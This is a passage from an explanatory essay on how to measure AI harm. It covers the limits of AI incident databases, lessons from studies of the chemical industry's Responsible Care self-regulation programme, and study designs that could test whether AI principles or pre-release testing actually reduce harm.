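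The entries also differ enormously in the scale of harm they cover. One covers a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, and another covers a different company's robot that did the same two days later. A single entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Another covers a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

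The total number of AI incidents for a past year can change. TechRound gives 346 incidents for 2025, while Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362. Both figures come from the same database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only a fraction of what people experience.

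The OECD's much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Entries dated 1 December include a plan to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling asset prices.

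Language models sort the news for the monitor, and some of their classifications are odd. One entry lists OpenAI models' break-in to a simulated network as harm that actually happened. It also mentions cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which seem to have their own entry.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only some events and that the OECD does not verify the reports. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may look like a new event. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, which makes long-term trends harder to interpret.

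According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This share doesn't measure the rate of harm either, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful, describing which subjects are getting more or less coverage.

### Twice as many reports from a safer system

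The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that reports double in a year while use triples and journalists get better at finding cases:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | 10 million | 30 million |
| **Harms per million uses** | 100 | 44 |
| **Actual harms** | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| **Share reported** | 10% | 15% |
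| **Reported incidents** | 100 | 200 |

The risk per use fell by more than half, but the number of people harmed rose by a third because so many more people used the system. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that AI had become twice as harmful.

The same 200 reports could also be consistent with an increase in harm. If journalists had lost interest and the share of harms reported had fallen to 5%, there would have been 4,000 harms, or 133 per million uses. Nobody could tell these possibilities apart using a database that records only the 200 reports.

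Waymo's crash rates are much more informative because the company has to report crashes and publishes its mileage. For most AI systems, outsiders know neither how many incidents occur nor how much the system is used. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their sample.

Better reporting can make a careful organisation look dangerous. A hospital that asks staff to report every AI error will probably record more errors than one that never asks. If a government punished hospitals with high counts, staff would have reason to stop reporting.

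### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning, and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

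King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required companies to do certain things but not to achieve particular results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. Many companies handle AI principles in a very similar way.

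The researchers had an unusually good source of data. American law required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, then calculated how dirty each facility was for its type:

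relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and sector

Members started out dirtier than non-members and improved no faster. After 1990 non-members began improving faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success.

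In some analyses, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, which meant relying on the few firms that joined or left. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

The comparison could still be unfair to Responsible Care. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may also have led campaigners to put more pressure on non-members. That would have helped to reduce pollution across the industry, but made the programme look less effective in the comparison.

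### Accidents and outside certification

Research on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

To correct for self-selection, the researchers used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some firms more likely to join. This method works only if that pressure affected accidents solely through membership. If it also made managers more careful about safety, the estimate overstates Responsible Care's effect. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save about $180 million a year, but such a large gap between estimates from two reasonable methods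 makes the size of the effect very uncertain.

Both findings could be right, because pollution and accidents are different outcomes. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, so its managers have more reason to follow a safety code than a code on routine emissions.

PIRG's *Irresponsible Care*, a report by a campaign group, counted 25,188 accidents at member companies' facilities from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline. That is a good reason to doubt the industry's publicity, but it doesn't refute Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, because there is no comparison group to show whether there would have been more accidents without the programme.

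The industry responded to criticism by changing the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replaced the old codes with a management system and introduced outside verification for a new security programme. From 2005, the industry required members to get third-party certification.

Two studies did not find a benefit from third-party certification, although it should have addressed a major weakness. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared changes at member and non-member facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

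The studies might have missed a modest improvement, especially in accidents, which are rare. But they are some evidence against the idea that auditing is enough to make principles work. An auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether the company produces less waste.

Responsible Care may have been better at protecting companies from each other's accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less damage to other companies after the programme began. AI companies could get a similar benefit from shared principles if the public blamed a scandal only on the company responsible. That might reward good behaviour, or it might only make the other companies less worried about their own conduct.

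King and Lenox contrast the programme with safety inspections by the American nuclear industry's own institute, which they describe as more successful. The institute could give its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This suggests that an outside inspector is more useful when somebody has the power to act on the findings. But nuclear and chemical companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that power.

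### The missing studies of AI

Nobody seems to have repeated King and Lenox's study with AI principles. The White House pledges would be an obvious subject, but Wang and colleagues scored companies on published evidence of compliance, not on harm. AI has no equivalent of the toxic release reports that covers companies with and without principles in the same way.

The most relevant findings concern outside scrutiny. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit of AI systems in which the auditors published gaps in error rates and the providers then narrowed them. The audit is evidence that a public test can improve a product, but an error rate is a proxy that does not measure how many people the errors had been hurting.

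The evidence on sandboxes has a similar gap. Studies of financial sandboxes have tended to measure whether firms raised more money or reached the market sooner. Either could be good for the economy, but a firm might attract investors and still sell customers something harmful. No study seems to have compared losses among customers of sandbox firms with losses among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether making developers test AI before release reduced harm.

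### Studies that could compare the two approaches

A government could randomise the order in which its agencies adopt a testing rule. Suppose it wants 60 agencies to test AI systems before using them, but can train staff at only 30 this year. It draws lots to choose those 30, and the others wait a year. A panel then re-examines 200 randomly chosen decisions from each agency, without knowing which agencies have started testing.

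That is 12,000 decisions, but decisions from one agency resemble each other because the same staff and software helped to make them. If the correlation between them is 0.02, they provide about as much information as:

12,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.02) ≈ 2,410 independent decisions

If agencies normally get 10% of decisions wrong, this trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 7% but would probably miss a fall to 9%. Re-examining 1,000 decisions per agency would raise the equivalent number of independent decisions to only about 2,860, so it would be better to recruit more agencies.

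The government could also randomly choose half of each group to receive a set of principles and training in how to use them. Comparing the four resulting groups would show whether principles add anything to tests. But waiting agencies might start testing early or copy what their neighbours learned, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

When a government won't randomise which companies must follow a rule, researchers can sometimes compare companies just above and below a legal threshold. For example, a law might require employers with at least 250 staff to test their hiring software. Employers with 255 staff are probably much like those with 245, so a sudden drop in wrongful rejections at 250 would be good evidence that the rule prevents them. Researchers would have to check whether companies were staying at 249 to avoid the rule, and the result might not apply to an employer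 with 50,000 staff.

They would also need data from companies that the rule does not cover. The toxic release reports lack such data, because factories below the threshold do not have to file them. Neither design would work well for the most advanced AI, since only a few companies develop it.

Organisations could improve measurement more cheaply by publicly registering their measures and stopping rules before a pilot starts. Doctronic, for example, could have specified in advance whether a second physician's approval would count as agreement. Registration makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards or leave a failed pilot unpublished, though it does not show what caused a result.

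| Design | Data needed | What would count against testing | What would count against principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random order of adoption** | Error rates for every agency, measured in the same way | Agencies that start early make as many errors as those still waiting | Agencies with principles make as many errors as those without, whether or not they also test |
| **Legal threshold** | Company size, and harm on both sides of the threshold | Harm does not drop where testing becomes compulsory | Harm does not drop where adopting principles becomes compulsory |
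| **Advance registration** | Measures, comparators and stopping limits from before the start, and all results afterwards | Organisations often carry on after a system fails its limit | Organisations with principles set no stricter limits and are no more likely to stop |

For the first two designs, a result of "no difference" would count against an approach only if the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement. One trial also would not show whether an approach works for every kind of AI. A rule might work well for welfare decisions, where a panel can re-examine the case documents, but badly for chatbots, where people disagree about which answers are harmful.

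### Proposals for better evidence

In the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (July 2026), Lee Tiedrich, a professor and consultant, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests often fail to predict how AI will perform in real use, because models get inflated scores or the test conditions are unrealistic. Tiedrich, whose views are not necessarily the OECD's, argues that better evaluation would help governments make decisions faster and with more confidence.

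Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends paying more attention to the applications people use, and not only to the models inside them. This is sensible, since a model that is harmless in one application can be dangerous in another that lets it send money. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for outside evaluators on choosing tests and finding out what a model can do at its best.

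These proposals would make test results more reliable, but would not show whether anyone acted on them or was better off.

Other proposals concern how harm is recorded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that organisations define and monitor incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare, and proposes a common reporting template. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It considers when reporting should be compulsory and how to collect voluntary reports and records of near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but didn't. Records of near misses are especially useful when the harm itself is rare.

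The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues want companies to disclose risks to the public as well as to investors. These changes would reveal more harms, so they would probably raise the number of reported incidents even if AI became safer. To calculate an incident rate, governments would also need companies to report how many people use each system and how often.
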